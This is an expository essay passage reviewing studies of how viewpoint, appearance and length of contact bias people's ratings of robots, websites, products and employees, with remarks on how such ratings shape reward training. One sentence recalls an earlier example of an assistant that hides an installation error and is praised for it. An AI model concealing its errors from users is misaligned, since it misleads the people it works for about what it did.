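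The camera experiments support a narrower claim than the "actor–observer asymmetry", the idea that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's behaviour by their character. Textbooks long treated this asymmetry as settled, but in 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies and found average effects between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The asymmetry appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones. His result doesn't undermine the camera experiments, because they changed what was in the picture, whereas the actor–observer claim concerns whose behaviour a person is explaining. How far an evaluator's role is from the actor's may therefore be a poor guide to how they will judge, unless one also knows what they could see.

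### One robot and three viewpoints

Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to robots. In their virtual scene, two groups of three pedestrians walk towards each other and a wheeled Toyota robot drives through, passing the nearest pedestrian at 0.95 metres and the farthest at 2.53 metres. Participants saw the scene through the eyes of either of these two pedestrians or from above, the view developers mostly use when designing and tuning a robot's navigation in simulation.

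The robot moved in three ways. A conventional route planner made it change lanes late, and a planner trained by reinforcement learning made it change lanes early, with similar passing distances. In the third version, the robot followed the early path and also nodded. Each of the 24 participants saw all nine combinations of movement and viewpoint, in varied orders. After each one, they rated the robot from 1 to 7 on sociability (warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly) and disturbance (scary, creepy, uncanny and weird). The average ratings were as follows.

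| Score | Robot's behaviour | From above | Nearest pedestrian | Farthest pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | late lane change | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Sociability | early lane change | 3.99 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Sociability | early lane change and nod | 3.99 | 4.48 | 4.71 |
| Disturbance | late lane change | 2.39 | 2.80 | 2.29 |
| Disturbance | early lane change | 2.31 | 2.51 | 1.92 |
| Disturbance | early lane change and nod | 2.07 | 2.91 | 2.47 |

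The viewpoints differed most clearly on disturbance, which averaged 2.74 for the nearest pedestrian, 2.26 from above and 2.23 for the farthest pedestrian across the three behaviours. The nearest pedestrian's score was significantly higher than those from above (p = 0.036) and for the farthest pedestrian (p = 0.008). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if viewpoint made no difference, and Agrawal and colleagues adjusted these values for the number of comparisons. Even the nearest pedestrian's average was well below the midpoint of 4, so people found the robot slightly unpleasant at close range but not alarming.

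The results for sociability are less clear. The nearest pedestrian's average was 3.71 and the farthest pedestrian's was 4.22, a significant difference (p = 0.0006). The overhead average of 3.96 lies between them and does not differ significantly from the nearest pedestrian's (p = 0.21). This doesn't establish that the two views agree, because the gap calculated from the published figures is 0.25 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35 either way. The true gap could be zero or larger than the 0.51 points between near and far.

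Averaging over the three behaviours also hides two opposite differences between viewpoints, which partly cancel out. Without the nod, viewers from above rated the robot 0.62 points more sociable than the nearest pedestrian did. With the nod, they rated it 0.49 points less sociable. Agrawal and colleagues did not report a test of either difference, but the first would matter to a developer whose robot doesn't nod.

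### What the nod changed

In the third version, the robot nodded from about 2.5 metres away at the pedestrian whose view the participant had. The nod raised the sociability rating by 0.98 points from the nearest pedestrian's view (p = 0.023) and by 0.71 from the farthest pedestrian's (p = 0.047). The average rating from above did not change. Disturbance ratings did not fall significantly from either pedestrian's view, and their averages rose by 0.40 points for the nearest and 0.55 for the farthest.

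The evidence for the friendlier impression is weak. Agrawal and colleagues did not correct these p-values for the number of tests, as they had for the viewpoints, and they call the farthest pedestrian's result non-significant even though its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The three sociability results would all remain significant if the same correction were applied to them alone, but none of the six results on the robot's behaviour would if all six were corrected together. With only 24 people, the study could also easily have missed a real change in disturbance.

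Agrawal and colleagues also had the robot slow to 60% of its normal speed while it nodded, to make the nod noticeable. A pedestrian might reasonably like a robot that slows down nearby, whether or not it nods. Slowing would be a substantive improvement in the robot's behaviour, and separating its effect from that of the gesture would require testing a robot that slows without nodding.

The experiment can't show how distance alone affects the weight people give to a feature they have noticed, because distance and salience changed together. The nod did most for the nearest pedestrian and nothing for the viewer overhead, which appears to contradict the suspicion that distant judges give more weight to conspicuous features. But a nod aimed at someone two metres away is presumably more noticeable to that person than to someone looking down on the top of a robot's head.

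The two scores may also measure different things. Before the trials, participants answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to robots. Those who felt more anxious about interacting with robots gave lower sociability ratings. This anxiety accounted for 39% of the differences between participants' sociability ratings, but it did not predict disturbance ratings. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sociability ratings depend largely on how anxious people already are about robots, and disturbance ratings on what the robot does. If this holds up in a larger sample, a developer who rewards high sociability ratings will partly be rewarding the robot for interacting with less anxious people.

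### When a viewpoint would change what training rewards

If everyone close to the robot rated it half a point lower than everyone watching from above, whatever it did, training on either group's judgments would produce the same robot under the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a viewpoint can change what training rewards only if it raises or lowers the score of one behaviour more than another.

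The average sociability scores are weak evidence of this. From above, the early and late lane changes scored almost the same (3.99 and 3.90), but the nearest pedestrian rated the early one 0.35 points higher (p = 0.009, uncorrected). Developers who compared the two planners from above would have little reason to choose the one the nearest pedestrian preferred.

Viewed from above, the nodding robot was rated the least disturbing of the three, but from both pedestrians' viewpoints it was rated the most disturbing. If this pattern is real, a developer who tried to reduce disturbance by watching from above would add the nod and make the robot slightly more disturbing to people on the ground. However, these gaps are only a few tenths of a point, and individual ratings varied by more than a point around their averages. Agrawal and colleagues report no test of whether viewpoint changed the effect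 of the nod, so the reversal might not appear in another group of 24.

Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023), in *Do it my way!*, compared two views of a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. Participants watched on a screen, either as the person being fed or as a caretaker looking on. Depending on the condition, they had no control over the arm, could stop it, or could stop it and adjust its position. The analysis used data from 15 of the 17 people recruited. On a five-point scale, comfort averaged 2.60 in the first-person view and 3.04 in the third-person view, a significant difference (p = 0.006). Trust averaged 2.87 and 3.22, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.076).

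As with the passing robot, the person in the robot's way was less comfortable than the onlooker. But the amount of control mattered much more than the viewpoint, with comfort rising from 1.83 with no control to 3.43 with full control. Viewpoint did not significantly change the effect of control on trust (p = 0.21) or comfort (p = 0.18), so there is no clear sign that users and caretakers would choose different designs, though fifteen people may be too few to reveal a difference.

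Besides seeing the scene from a different camera, participants in the third-person view had to imagine being responsible for someone else, and some worried about hurting that person. The keys were also laid out for the first-person view, so these participants had to press the opposite key to move the arm correctly. Either difficulty could have lowered their ratings, in which case the true effect of watching from outside may be larger than Kapoor and colleagues measured.

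### Screens, headsets and live robots

Most people who rate robots watch them on video rather than in person, which is inexpensive and lets every judge see exactly the same thing. Virtual reality is a compromise between the two. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback in Preference-Based Robot Learning*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) collected preferences about a robot's navigation both on a flat screen and in virtual reality. Agrawal and colleagues, who built a similar set-up, credit that work with showing that virtual reality makes people more engaged and more aware of space. Being more aware of space should help people judge how close a robot came. Engagement is less clearly an advantage, because a robot's gestures may also have more effect on an engaged judge.

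In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) built two versions of a small tabletop robot that makes small talk, and the same version did better both in person and on video. One ran on an ordinary language model, which tended to lecture and offer help. The other, which did better, added a second model that monitored the replies and corrected the first model when it drifted away from small talk. Of the 25 people who talked to both versions in person, 21 complained about the ordinary version's replies, while 23 called the corrected version's replies relevant, natural or human-like.

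Another 100 people watched videos of five of these participants interacting with each version. They rated the corrected version 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales of naturalness, human-likeness, responsiveness and casualness. Rating videos would have been good enough for choosing between the two versions.

That is weaker than showing that the medium makes no difference. The people who met the robot gave comments but no scores, so nobody can compare the size of the preference between the two groups. The online viewers were also older, with an average age of 43 against 25. The corrected version may have been so much better that any method would have revealed it. Comparing two similarly good robots would be a harder test.

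The live conversations also produced a small example of the halo effect. Ten people mentioned the robot's delay before it spoke. Those describing the ordinary version all called the delay something like awkward or slow, while those describing the corrected version all called it something like human-like or thoughtful. A developer who asked only about timing would have heard that it was a problem in one version and a strength in the other, even though the delay came mainly from processing speech, which both versions had to do. The researchers evened out the delays in the online videos, although some irregular pauses remained.

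### Checking judges against the facts

A difference in judgments between viewpoints does not show which judges are right, and few of these experiments provide a way to check. The clips of the falling cup are an exception, because the actors knocked it over on purpose. Viewers who could see the actor's limbs were more certain that the act was intentional, so their judgments were more accurate.

Experts doubt Page's confession, but nobody has proved that he didn't kill his girlfriend. As another partial check, Lassiter and colleagues therefore describe a later experiment on Peter Reilly, who confessed after intensive questioning to killing his mother. Two years after his conviction, new evidence showed that he could not have done it. Mock jurors were more likely to reach the correct verdict when the camera had faced the interrogator than when it had faced Reilly or shown both men equally.

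But a camera angle that makes jurors more lenient will seem to make them more accurate whenever the suspect is innocent. To find out whether the angle helps them tell true confessions from false ones, the experiment would also need a suspect known to be guilty. Lassiter and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it.

The robot studies lack even a partial check of this kind. The nearest pedestrian can report their own discomfort better than anyone else, including an overhead viewer, but no viewpoint has that authority on how sociable the robot is. Agrawal and colleagues collected only ratings, and their participants knew that the robot could not hit them. They think that a real robot, with its noise and weight, might provoke stronger reactions. Kapoor and colleagues' participants also watched on a screen, as a spoon approached a mouth. With a physical robot, researchers could record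 how far pedestrians step aside or how much of a meal someone eats, and test which viewpoint's ratings best predict those outcomes.

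## Product ratings before and after use

Usability researchers routinely measure task performance, which the robot experiments did not. They ask people to do something with a product, such as find a price on a website, and record whether they succeed and how long they take. If people also rate the product before and after the task, researchers can check both ratings against performance.

A product's usability is how well its intended users can do what they want with it. Expected usability is a person's rating before using the product, often based on a picture, and experienced usability is the rating after using it. Both are opinions, so researchers keep them separate from task performance.

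Interest in first impressions goes back to 1995, when Kurosu and Kashimura asked 252 people to rate 26 screen layouts for a cash machine. According to Grishin's *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* (2019), people tended to think that the layouts they found beautiful also looked easy to use. The correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. How easy a layout looked had much less to do with the features its designer had chosen to make it easy. Researchers call the influence of looks on usability ratings the aesthetic-usability effect and often explain it as a halo effect.

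### Ten websites, seen and then used

*Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* (Thielsch et al., 2015) compared first impressions with performance, using 57 students and ten German websites. The students saw a screenshot of each home page three times, for 50, 500 and 10,000 milliseconds, in varying order. Each time, they rated the site's usability on a six-point scale. They then used each live site to answer one question, with no time limit, and rated its usability again. Finally, they rated how attractive each screenshot was.

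The table gives the correlations across the ten sites, based on the students' average ratings.

| Usability rating | Rating after use | Correct answers | Time taken | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after 50 milliseconds | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| after 500 milliseconds | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.75 |
| after 10 seconds | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.84 |
| after use | – | 0.62 | −0.86 | 0.05 |

Before use, the ratings followed looks and had almost nothing to do with performance. After use, the reverse was true. Looking at the page 200 times longer made little difference. A screenshot doesn't show where a link leads, however long a person studies it, so the students apparently needed better coverage of the site more than extra time.

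Using the sites changed which ones people preferred, but the average rating across all sites was between 3.76 and 3.82 in every condition. A researcher who compared only the averages would have missed the change. First impressions can also be consistent without being accurate. Thielsch et al. cite work by Lindgaard and colleagues in which usability ratings after 50 milliseconds were very stable, with a correlation of 0.92.

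These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten sites. The correlation of 0.19 between the ten-second rating and the rating after use is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.7. Thielsch et al. also repeated the analysis separately for each student, to check whether averaging the students' ratings had hidden a relation. The typical correlation between expected usability and performance was again close to zero (between −0.09 and 0.03), while ratings after use had a typical correlation of −0.61 with the time taken.

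The later ratings may also have been accurate because each student did only one task per site and then rated little more than how that task went. Someone who returned to the site for other purposes might rate it differently.

The study also can't establish that looks caused the high first ratings. A clear layout may make a page seem both attractive and easy to use, so the two ratings could rise together without either influencing the other. Testing the effect of looks requires changing a product's appearance while keeping everything else the same.

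### A cash machine and an online shop

Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, collected ratings of a simulated cash machine before and after use. They asked 132 engineering students to rate nine layouts, which contained the same buttons and displays in different arrangements. Each student then used a layout that they had found very attractive, unattractive or in between. For half the students, the machine had added delays averaging nine seconds per task and buttons that failed to respond to the first press. These students took 37.5 seconds per task, compared with 23.5 seconds for the others.

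After 11 tasks, the students with attractive layouts rated the machine as more usable than the students with unattractive ones (p < 0.01), although the attractive layouts were not quicker to use. The delays and faulty buttons had no significant effect on the usability ratings. The correlation between ratings of looks and usability was 0.66 before use and 0.71 afterwards, so there was no sign that experience had weakened it.

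This directly challenges the idea that people stop judging a product by its appearance once they have used it. Ratings of how much information the screen contained had little to do with its looks, so people also don't seem to have simply given attractive layouts high marks for everything.

Tractinsky and colleagues caution that the students used the machine only briefly. Each student also used it at only one speed, and without a faster machine for comparison, a few seconds' delay may have seemed normal for a cash machine. The analysis left out eight students who had seen little difference between their most and least attractive layouts. This makes the effect of looks easier to detect, but it makes the results less applicable to people who don't care much about layout.

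Ratings of the attractive layouts fell after use, and ratings of the unattractive ones rose. Tractinsky and colleagues suggest that people grew fond of whatever they had to work with. But the researchers had assigned many students to layouts with extreme ratings. An extreme rating is partly due to chance, so a second rating tends to be closer to the average even if nobody's opinion has changed.

Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, found almost the reverse. They built four versions of an online shop, combining an attractive or ugly design with good or poor usability, and gave each of 80 people one version. The participants rated the shop from a screenshot, searched it for four items, and rated it again. The shop's looks had no effect on usability ratings before or after use. After using the shop, however, people rated it as less attractive if its usability was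 poor, apparently because they were frustrated.

A halo can therefore start from usability as well as from looks. A designer who hears that a shop is ugly might commission new graphics when the problem is that customers can't find anything. Tuch and colleagues describe this effect as conditional on a strong difference in usability combined with a medium to large difference in looks.

### A phone, a coffee machine and a patient website

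Both experiments ended after one session, so they can't show what happens when people use a product for longer. In *The Influence of Product Aesthetics and Usability over the Course of Time* (2012), Sonderegger, Zbinden and colleagues had 60 students use an unfamiliar mobile phone as their only phone for two weeks. Half the students received a phone with a black casing and a blue and turquoise display, while the other half received one in a clashing combination of magenta, amber and green. Separately, the researchers made half the phones harder to read by using grey text and removing the labels from the menu icons.

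On the first day, students with the attractive phone gave it higher marks for information quality, which covered questions such as whether the phone's information was clear. This advantage shrank over time and was gone by the second week (p < 0.01 for the change). The readable phone kept its advantage throughout (3.92 against 3.09 on a scale from 0 to 6).

The weighting link predicts that a conspicuous feature loses influence as contact time grows, as it did here. The students still noticed the colours, since they continued to rate the black phone as better looking, by 3.61 to 3.21. But its looks no longer affected what they thought of the information.

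Most of the other measures, however, did not follow the pattern:

- Looks had no significant effect, at any time, on the questionnaire's other two parts, which covered the phone's usefulness and its interface.
- A short usability diary, which the students filled in twice a day, showed no significant effect of looks either.
- Neither looks nor readability significantly changed how many tasks the students completed or how long they took.
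- The clashing colours made students tenser only at first, but so did the poor readability, so fading wasn't peculiar to looks.

The setting also changed, from a laboratory for the students' first ratings to everyday life for all the later ones, and this might explain some of the fading. Sonderegger and colleagues reply that mood and tension kept changing between the first and second weeks, when the students had already left the laboratory. This makes the change of setting a less likely explanation for those measures, but doesn't rule it out for information quality.

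Two of the same researchers later ran a longer test with a different product. In *Visual aesthetics and user experience*, Sauer and Sonderegger (2022) invited 110 people to operate an expensive coffee machine once a week for seven weeks. Some used a plain black machine, while others used one with a covering called "chaos", which a pilot group had found the ugliest of five designs. They also made half the machines harder to operate by turning the display to full brightness, which reduced its contrast, and by replacing words with numbers, so that "espresso" became "6".

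The participants noticed the difference in looks, but it did not affect their usability ratings in any week, including the first. The harder display lowered the usability ratings, and it slowed people down, especially in the first two weeks. It also lowered the ratings of the machine's looks, as in the online shop, although here the glaring display may have been ugly in itself.

Sauer and Sonderegger offer four possible explanations for the missing effect:

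1. People judge a coffee machine partly by sound, smell and taste. In earlier research by Fenko and colleagues, buyers of coffee makers thought looks very important at the time of purchase but much less so four weeks later.
2. People may care less about the looks of a laboratory's coffee machine than about those of a phone they carry around.
3. A coffee machine is fairly simple, so people can judge its usability directly and don't need to guess from its appearance.
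4. Participants used the machine for several minutes before rating it, which may already have been enough to remove the effect.

The last explanation would also reconcile this result with the website results in Thielsch et al., where looks mattered before use but not afterwards. But it doesn't fit the cash machine results, where looks still influenced the ratings after 11 tasks.

In Grishin's experiment, 117 online workers used a mock website for patients on four consecutive days. Each day they did the same three tasks, including finding a test result and booking an appointment. An attractive design had no significant effect on their usability ratings (p = 0.41), while easier navigation raised them (p = 0.001).

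Over the four days, people became faster and their usability ratings rose, but they did not complete more tasks correctly. They averaged about 0.4 correct tasks out of three on the difficult version and 1.3 on the easier one. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. People who had at first given up on a task later reached an answer, often a wrong one, and seem to have counted it as a success.

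More time with the product didn't give these users better coverage, because they never saw the consequences of their mistakes. They were in much the same position as the user in the earlier installation example, who praises an assistant after it has hidden an error. Grishin also analysed only people who completed all four days. Dissatisfied users may have dropped out, but that wouldn't explain why ratings rose among those who stayed.

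### Why the results differ

The five experiments that varied looks and usability separately differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Difference in rated looks | Difference in usability | Effect of looks on usability ratings after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractinsky and colleagues, cash machine | 8.3 against 2.1 (scale 1–10) | 14 seconds per task | yes |
| Sonderegger and colleagues, phone | 3.6 against 3.2 (scale 0–6) | no significant difference in performance | on one measure, fading |
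| Tuch and colleagues, online shop | 4.3 against 2.2 (scale 1–7) | large enough to cause frustration | none found |
| Grishin, patient website | 5.3 against 2.2 (scale 0–10) | 1.3 against 0.4 correct tasks out of three | none found |
| Sauer and Sonderegger, coffee machine | moderate | slower, with more unnecessary steps | none found |

Looks may have an effect only when the difference in looks is large, but the evidence is mixed. Tractinsky and colleagues had by far the largest difference, partly because they used each student's own taste, and Grishin suspects that the attractive patient website wasn't attractive enough. But the phones had the smallest gap in the table, and looks still influenced one of their ratings. The figures are also hard to compare, because the phone users rated only the phone they had, whereas the people who rated the patient website could compare all its versions.

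The severity of the usability problems may matter more. Users of the cash machine and the phone could nearly always complete their tasks. In the online shop and on the patient website, poor usability caused frustration or failure, and the ratings followed usability. Perhaps looks influence a rating mainly when performance tells the judge little. Smith and Miller's sentence experiment supports this idea, since word order mattered far less than relevant facts. The coffee machine is harder to explain this way, because looks had no effect even though its usability problems were fairly mild and the experimenters helped anyone who got stuck.

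The rating scale could also contribute. Tractinsky and colleagues asked a single question about usability, on the same ten-point scale as their question about looks. The coffee machine and patient website experiments used the System Usability Scale, which has ten more specific statements. Specific questions may leave less room for a general impression. The effect for the phones also depended on which part of the questionnaire the researchers examined.

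Personal taste may also play a part. Among people who used the same version of the patient website, those who found it more attractive also tended to rate it as more usable, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.55 on the first day for one of the scales. In the coffee machine study, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.50 every week, even though changing the machine's covering had no effect on usability ratings. Grishin suspects that some people give high marks to everything. People's own liking for a design may also influence their usability ratings, and the researchers' idea of an attractive design may be a poor substitute for it. This would help explain why Tractinsky and colleagues, who let the students' own tastes decide which designs counted as attractive, found the strongest effect.

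The null results also don't rule out a modest effect of looks after use. With about 55 people at each level of looks, as in the coffee machine study, an experiment has roughly a 74% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation and would often miss a smaller one. However, the evidence contradicts the claim that people generally ignore how well a product works.

### When attractive designs work better

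Whether the gap link holds for looks depends on whether people perform better with attractive designs. Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues (2019), in *Visual aesthetics and performance*, pooled 25 studies and found that attractive designs improved performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. This is a small advantage, meaning that a random person using the attractive version would outperform a random person using the unattractive one about 53% of the time.

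A newer analysis by Schlamann, Nestler and Thielsch covers 31 studies with 18,794 participants. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026), it found that attractive design had a small to medium benefit, larger than in 2019, on outcomes such as speed and accuracy, and no evidence that it generally makes performance worse. The researchers included only studies in which users had noticed the difference in looks. This is sensible, since they can't learn much about beauty from a difference users didn't notice, but it may partly explain why the estimate rose.

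These results count against a strong version of the gap link, at least for interfaces. A judge who knows nothing else about two websites has some reason to expect the more attractive one to work slightly better. But the students who rated screenshots relied on looks far more than a small average benefit would justify, and their ratings did not predict performance among the ten websites. The benefit also varied considerably between studies, so a particular attractive design may not work better.

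### Feature fatigue

A shopper can read a product's list of features in the store, but learns how awkward the product is to use only by using it. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005), in *Feature Fatigue*, studied how people weigh a product's capability (what it can do) against its usability before and after trying it. Their participants were undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190 according to CBS News, and the products were digital audio and video players simulated on a computer.

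In the first study, people who had not used the players expected those with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and still preferred them. *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, reports, for example, that participants were initially more inclined to choose a video player with 21 features than one with seven. In the second study, people chose the features for their own player and again expected more features to make it harder to use.

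The third study compared ratings before and after use for players with few, some or many features. In people's overall evaluations, usability counted for more after use than before, and capability counted for less. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Feature Fatigue*, both experts and novices could experience the problem.

The shift was large enough to change which product most people preferred. The Robert H. Smith School of Business reported in *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006) that 66% of participants preferred the model with the most features before use. Among those who had used a player, 56% preferred a simpler model, so at most 44% preferred the one with the most features. The business school attributes the two figures to different studies, so they don't show the same people changing their minds.

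*Defeating Feature Fatigue*, CBS News' summary of the researchers' own magazine article, states that people who haven't used a product judge it only by its features and don't consider whether it is easy to use. The first study, however, suggests that people do expect extra features to make a product harder to use, but give this too little weight. More recent experiments support this. *Marketers Can Manage 'Feature Creep'*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that people again expected products with more features to be more capable and less easy to use, particularly when the features had little in common. Simply warning buyers that extra features make a product harder to use may therefore not help much, and some researchers have instead asked them to estimate how much they would use each feature before choosing.

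Thompson and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how many features a firm should include. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a product with $n$ features has a capability worth $4\sqrt{n}$, so each further feature adds less than the one before, while every feature adds one unit of difficulty. People count capability at double its value before use and at its actual value afterwards. The product's appeal in the shop is then $8\sqrt{n} - n$, and the user's later satisfaction is $4\sqrt{n} - n$.

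| Features | Appeal before use | Satisfaction after use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

A firm that wants only to win the first sale should include 16 features, although the user would be happiest with four. If the firm cares equally about the first sale and satisfaction, which brings customers back, it should include nine. The best number falls further as future sales become more important. Thompson and colleagues reach the same general conclusion and suggest that firms offer several specialised products with a limited number of features each, instead of one product that does everything.

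Satisfaction after use is still an opinion, and the participants had only a short time with the simulated players. *Prior Valuation Bias* (2022) describes an experiment with a more independent measure, the payoff from playing a computer game. Players could buy extra controls, and on average they were willing to pay more than they could reasonably hope to earn back through higher scores. Buyers soon stopped using the controls and ended up with lower payoffs than players who declined them or were never offered them. Because the buyers chose to buy, they may have differed from the other players in ways that also affected their scores.

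The researchers also concluded that the buyers had abandoned the new controls after trying them too briefly. People may therefore overvalue a complex product before they try it and undervalue it after ten minutes of use, when they know how awkward it is but may not yet have learned to do anything useful with it.

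## Ratings of robots and workers as contact lengthens

Managers have far longer than ten minutes to judge an employee, sometimes decades. In *Interrater Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (1990), the psychologist Hannah Rothstein studied ratings of 9,975 supervisors in 79 organisations, with service ranging from two weeks to more than 20 years. Each supervisor was rated by their direct manager and someone else well placed to judge.

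Rothstein used length of service as a stand-in for how much two raters had been able to observe. Their agreement rose steeply over roughly the first year, then levelled off at a correlation of about 0.55 for ratings of how well people carried out their duties.

If $S$ is the variation in ratings that the two raters share, and $E$ is the variation peculiar to each, the correlation between them is

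$$r = \frac{S}{S + E}$$

A correlation of 0.55 between two raters means that a little over half of the variation in one rater's marks reflects something the other also picked up. If the raters' errors are independent, the average marks from two such raters would correlate at 0.71 with the average from another two. Adding a second rater therefore improves reliability more than further years of observation did.

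Under the formula, agreement can also rise without anyone becoming a better judge. If managers give most newcomers much the same mark, $S$ might be only half of $E$, which makes the correlation 0.33. If the marks later spread out until $S$ equals $E$, the correlation rises to 0.50 even though $E$ hasn't changed. When Rothstein adjusted for the spread of the ratings, length of service no longer helped to predict agreement about duties, and it helped only slightly with agreement about abilities.

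That may mean long contact does little to improve a manager's judgment. But a manager who hardly knows five newcomers has good reason to give them similar marks. In that case, adjusting for the growing spread removes part of what the manager has learned. Rothstein also compared people with different lengths of service instead of following the same people, so the results could partly reflect which employees had been dismissed or promoted.

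Other research supports a moderate ceiling on agreement between raters. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) pooled earlier studies and put the average agreement between supervisors at 0.52, although Rothstein's data made up about three-quarters of the sample. Raters' agreement with their own earlier ratings was higher, at about 0.81, so long contact might make a manager's opinion more stable without bringing it closer to a colleague's. Borman's *Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings* (1978) used raters who knew the two jobs well and had ample opportunity to observe the performers, but their agreement was still far from perfect.

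None of these figures measures accuracy. If two managers both judge a salesperson by how confidently she speaks in meetings, each further meeting gives them a steadier impression of her confidence. They agree more, but neither learns whether her customers come back. Their agreement may also rise because they hear the same office gossip or talk to each other.

### Novelty, familiarity and first impressions

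Studies of robots more often test whether the average rating goes up or down. On the simplest account, a novelty effect inflates early ratings, which then fall. The mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after meeting it repeatedly, would instead make ratings rise. Or people may form an impression at the first meeting and keep it.

These accounts are compatible. Someone might tire of a robot's jokes while growing fond of the robot, and never change their mind about how clever it is. Much of the research on acceptance doesn't help to tell the accounts apart. The review *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots* reports that the studies it covered assessed acceptance without considering contact time.

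### Six months with a robot rabbit

Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk placed 70 Karotz robots in people's homes for up to six months. Karotz is a 30-centimetre robot rabbit with moving ears and an internet connection. It read out news, weather forecasts and reminders, and occasionally spoke a random phrase. The researchers collected questionnaires and interviews at six points, from two weeks before the robot arrived to six months after. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports that ratings fell at first and later rose.

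The fall fits the novelty account. The researchers attribute the later rise to mere exposure, but participants dropping out could produce the same pattern. In *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) describe 97 interviews with 21 of the participants. All 21 gave interviews before the robot came and on the day it arrived, then 18 did after two weeks, 17 after a month, 13 after two months and 7 after six months. By two months, those who rejected the robot had left, and those who remained were more positive about its benefits.

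An invented example shows how large the effect of dropout could be. Of 21 people, seven start by rating the robot 6, seven rate it 5 and seven rate it 3. Everyone's opinion drops by one point in the first two weeks and never recovers. The least satisfied seven then leave, and the middle seven leave later.

| | Arrival | Two weeks | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still taking part | 21 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
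| Their average rating | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Average if nobody had left | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The published curve would fall and then rise above its starting point, even though every participant likes the robot less than on the first day. Comparing the last seven people's ratings with their own earlier ones would show the drop from 6 to 5. If the late rise in the real questionnaires also appears when the same people are compared over time, dropout can't have caused it. Even then, the finding would apply only to people who chose to keep using the robot.

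Participants who completed both the questionnaires and the interviews could keep their robot. This may have made the sorting stronger, because keeping the robot is a better incentive for someone who likes it.

A genuine rise could also come from changes to the robot rather than familiarity. Owners changed the settings, removed applications that didn't suit them and installed others. Personalisation made up 3% of the experiences that interviewees described after two weeks, and 11% after one and two months. Someone who then rates the robot higher may be correctly judging that it has become more useful.

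The home study only partly supports the idea that people reward show at first and substance later. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), by the same team, draws on the reasons people gave for stopping and concludes that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, and useful to keep them. But *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* lists attractiveness, enjoyment and the sense of social presence alongside usefulness among the factors that mattered after people had adopted the robot. At six months, most of the remaining interviewees who saw benefits valued its company above its practical uses, while some others were bored. Company may itself be a large part of a companion robot's substance.

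The novelty wore off for the interviewees after about two months, whereas earlier research on smartphones found that it lasted four weeks. A five-week robot study may therefore end while participants still find the robot new.

### Ten conversations with Pepper

In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (2023), Laban, Kappas and colleagues recruited 40 people in Great Britain, nearly all of whom had no experience with robots. The participants talked to the humanoid robot Pepper over Zoom twice a week for five weeks. Only one left, so dropout is not a plausible explanation for the results. Participants received £3 a session and a £20 bonus for completing all ten, which would have encouraged even unimpressed people to stay.

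Pepper asked about everyday matters such as work, money and friendships, and for half the participants the questions related these topics to the Covid-19 pandemic. Over the ten sessions, people disclosed more to the robot, rated it as more social and more competent, and found its replies more comforting. *User experience of human-robot long-term interactions* (2022), an earlier report on ten sessions with Pepper, found that ratings of the conversations and of Pepper's communication skills also rose with both sets of questions.

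This pattern is the opposite of what the simple novelty account predicts, but it fits the mere exposure effect. According to *FORRT's Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Laban and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with informal caregivers.

The rise in rated competence is harder to interpret, because Pepper wasn't learning. A hidden experimenter chose its lines from a fixed list, and many were as simple as "I understand" or "That's amazing". Pepper did use people's names from the second session on, and the experimenter may have become better at picking replies. The participants may also have learned how to talk to it, which would have made the conversations go better. If the conversations didn't improve, people were giving higher ratings to a skill that hadn't changed.

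The study had no comparison group that talked to a person or to a plainer machine, so the rise might reflect growing comfort with the routine as much as any liking for Pepper. At the usual five to ten minutes per conversation, each participant also spent only 50 to 100 minutes with the robot over the five weeks, so the novelty may not have worn off.

### Differences that last and differences that fade

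As with viewpoints, longer contact can change what training rewards only if it changes the gap between one robot's ratings and another's.

*The persistence of first impressions* (2021) reports an experiment in which 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. The robots varied in how humanlike they were. People settled on a view of the robot's competence soonest, while their sense of threat fluctuated the most. Differences in how people saw the more and less humanlike robots persisted across the sessions.

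The result suggests that first impressions last, at least over a few weeks. If a humanlike appearance is superficial, the result also counts against the weighting link. It is also a reason to doubt any single figure for how long people need with a robot before their ratings are meaningful. One session might be enough for a stable rating of competence but far too little for a stable rating of threat.

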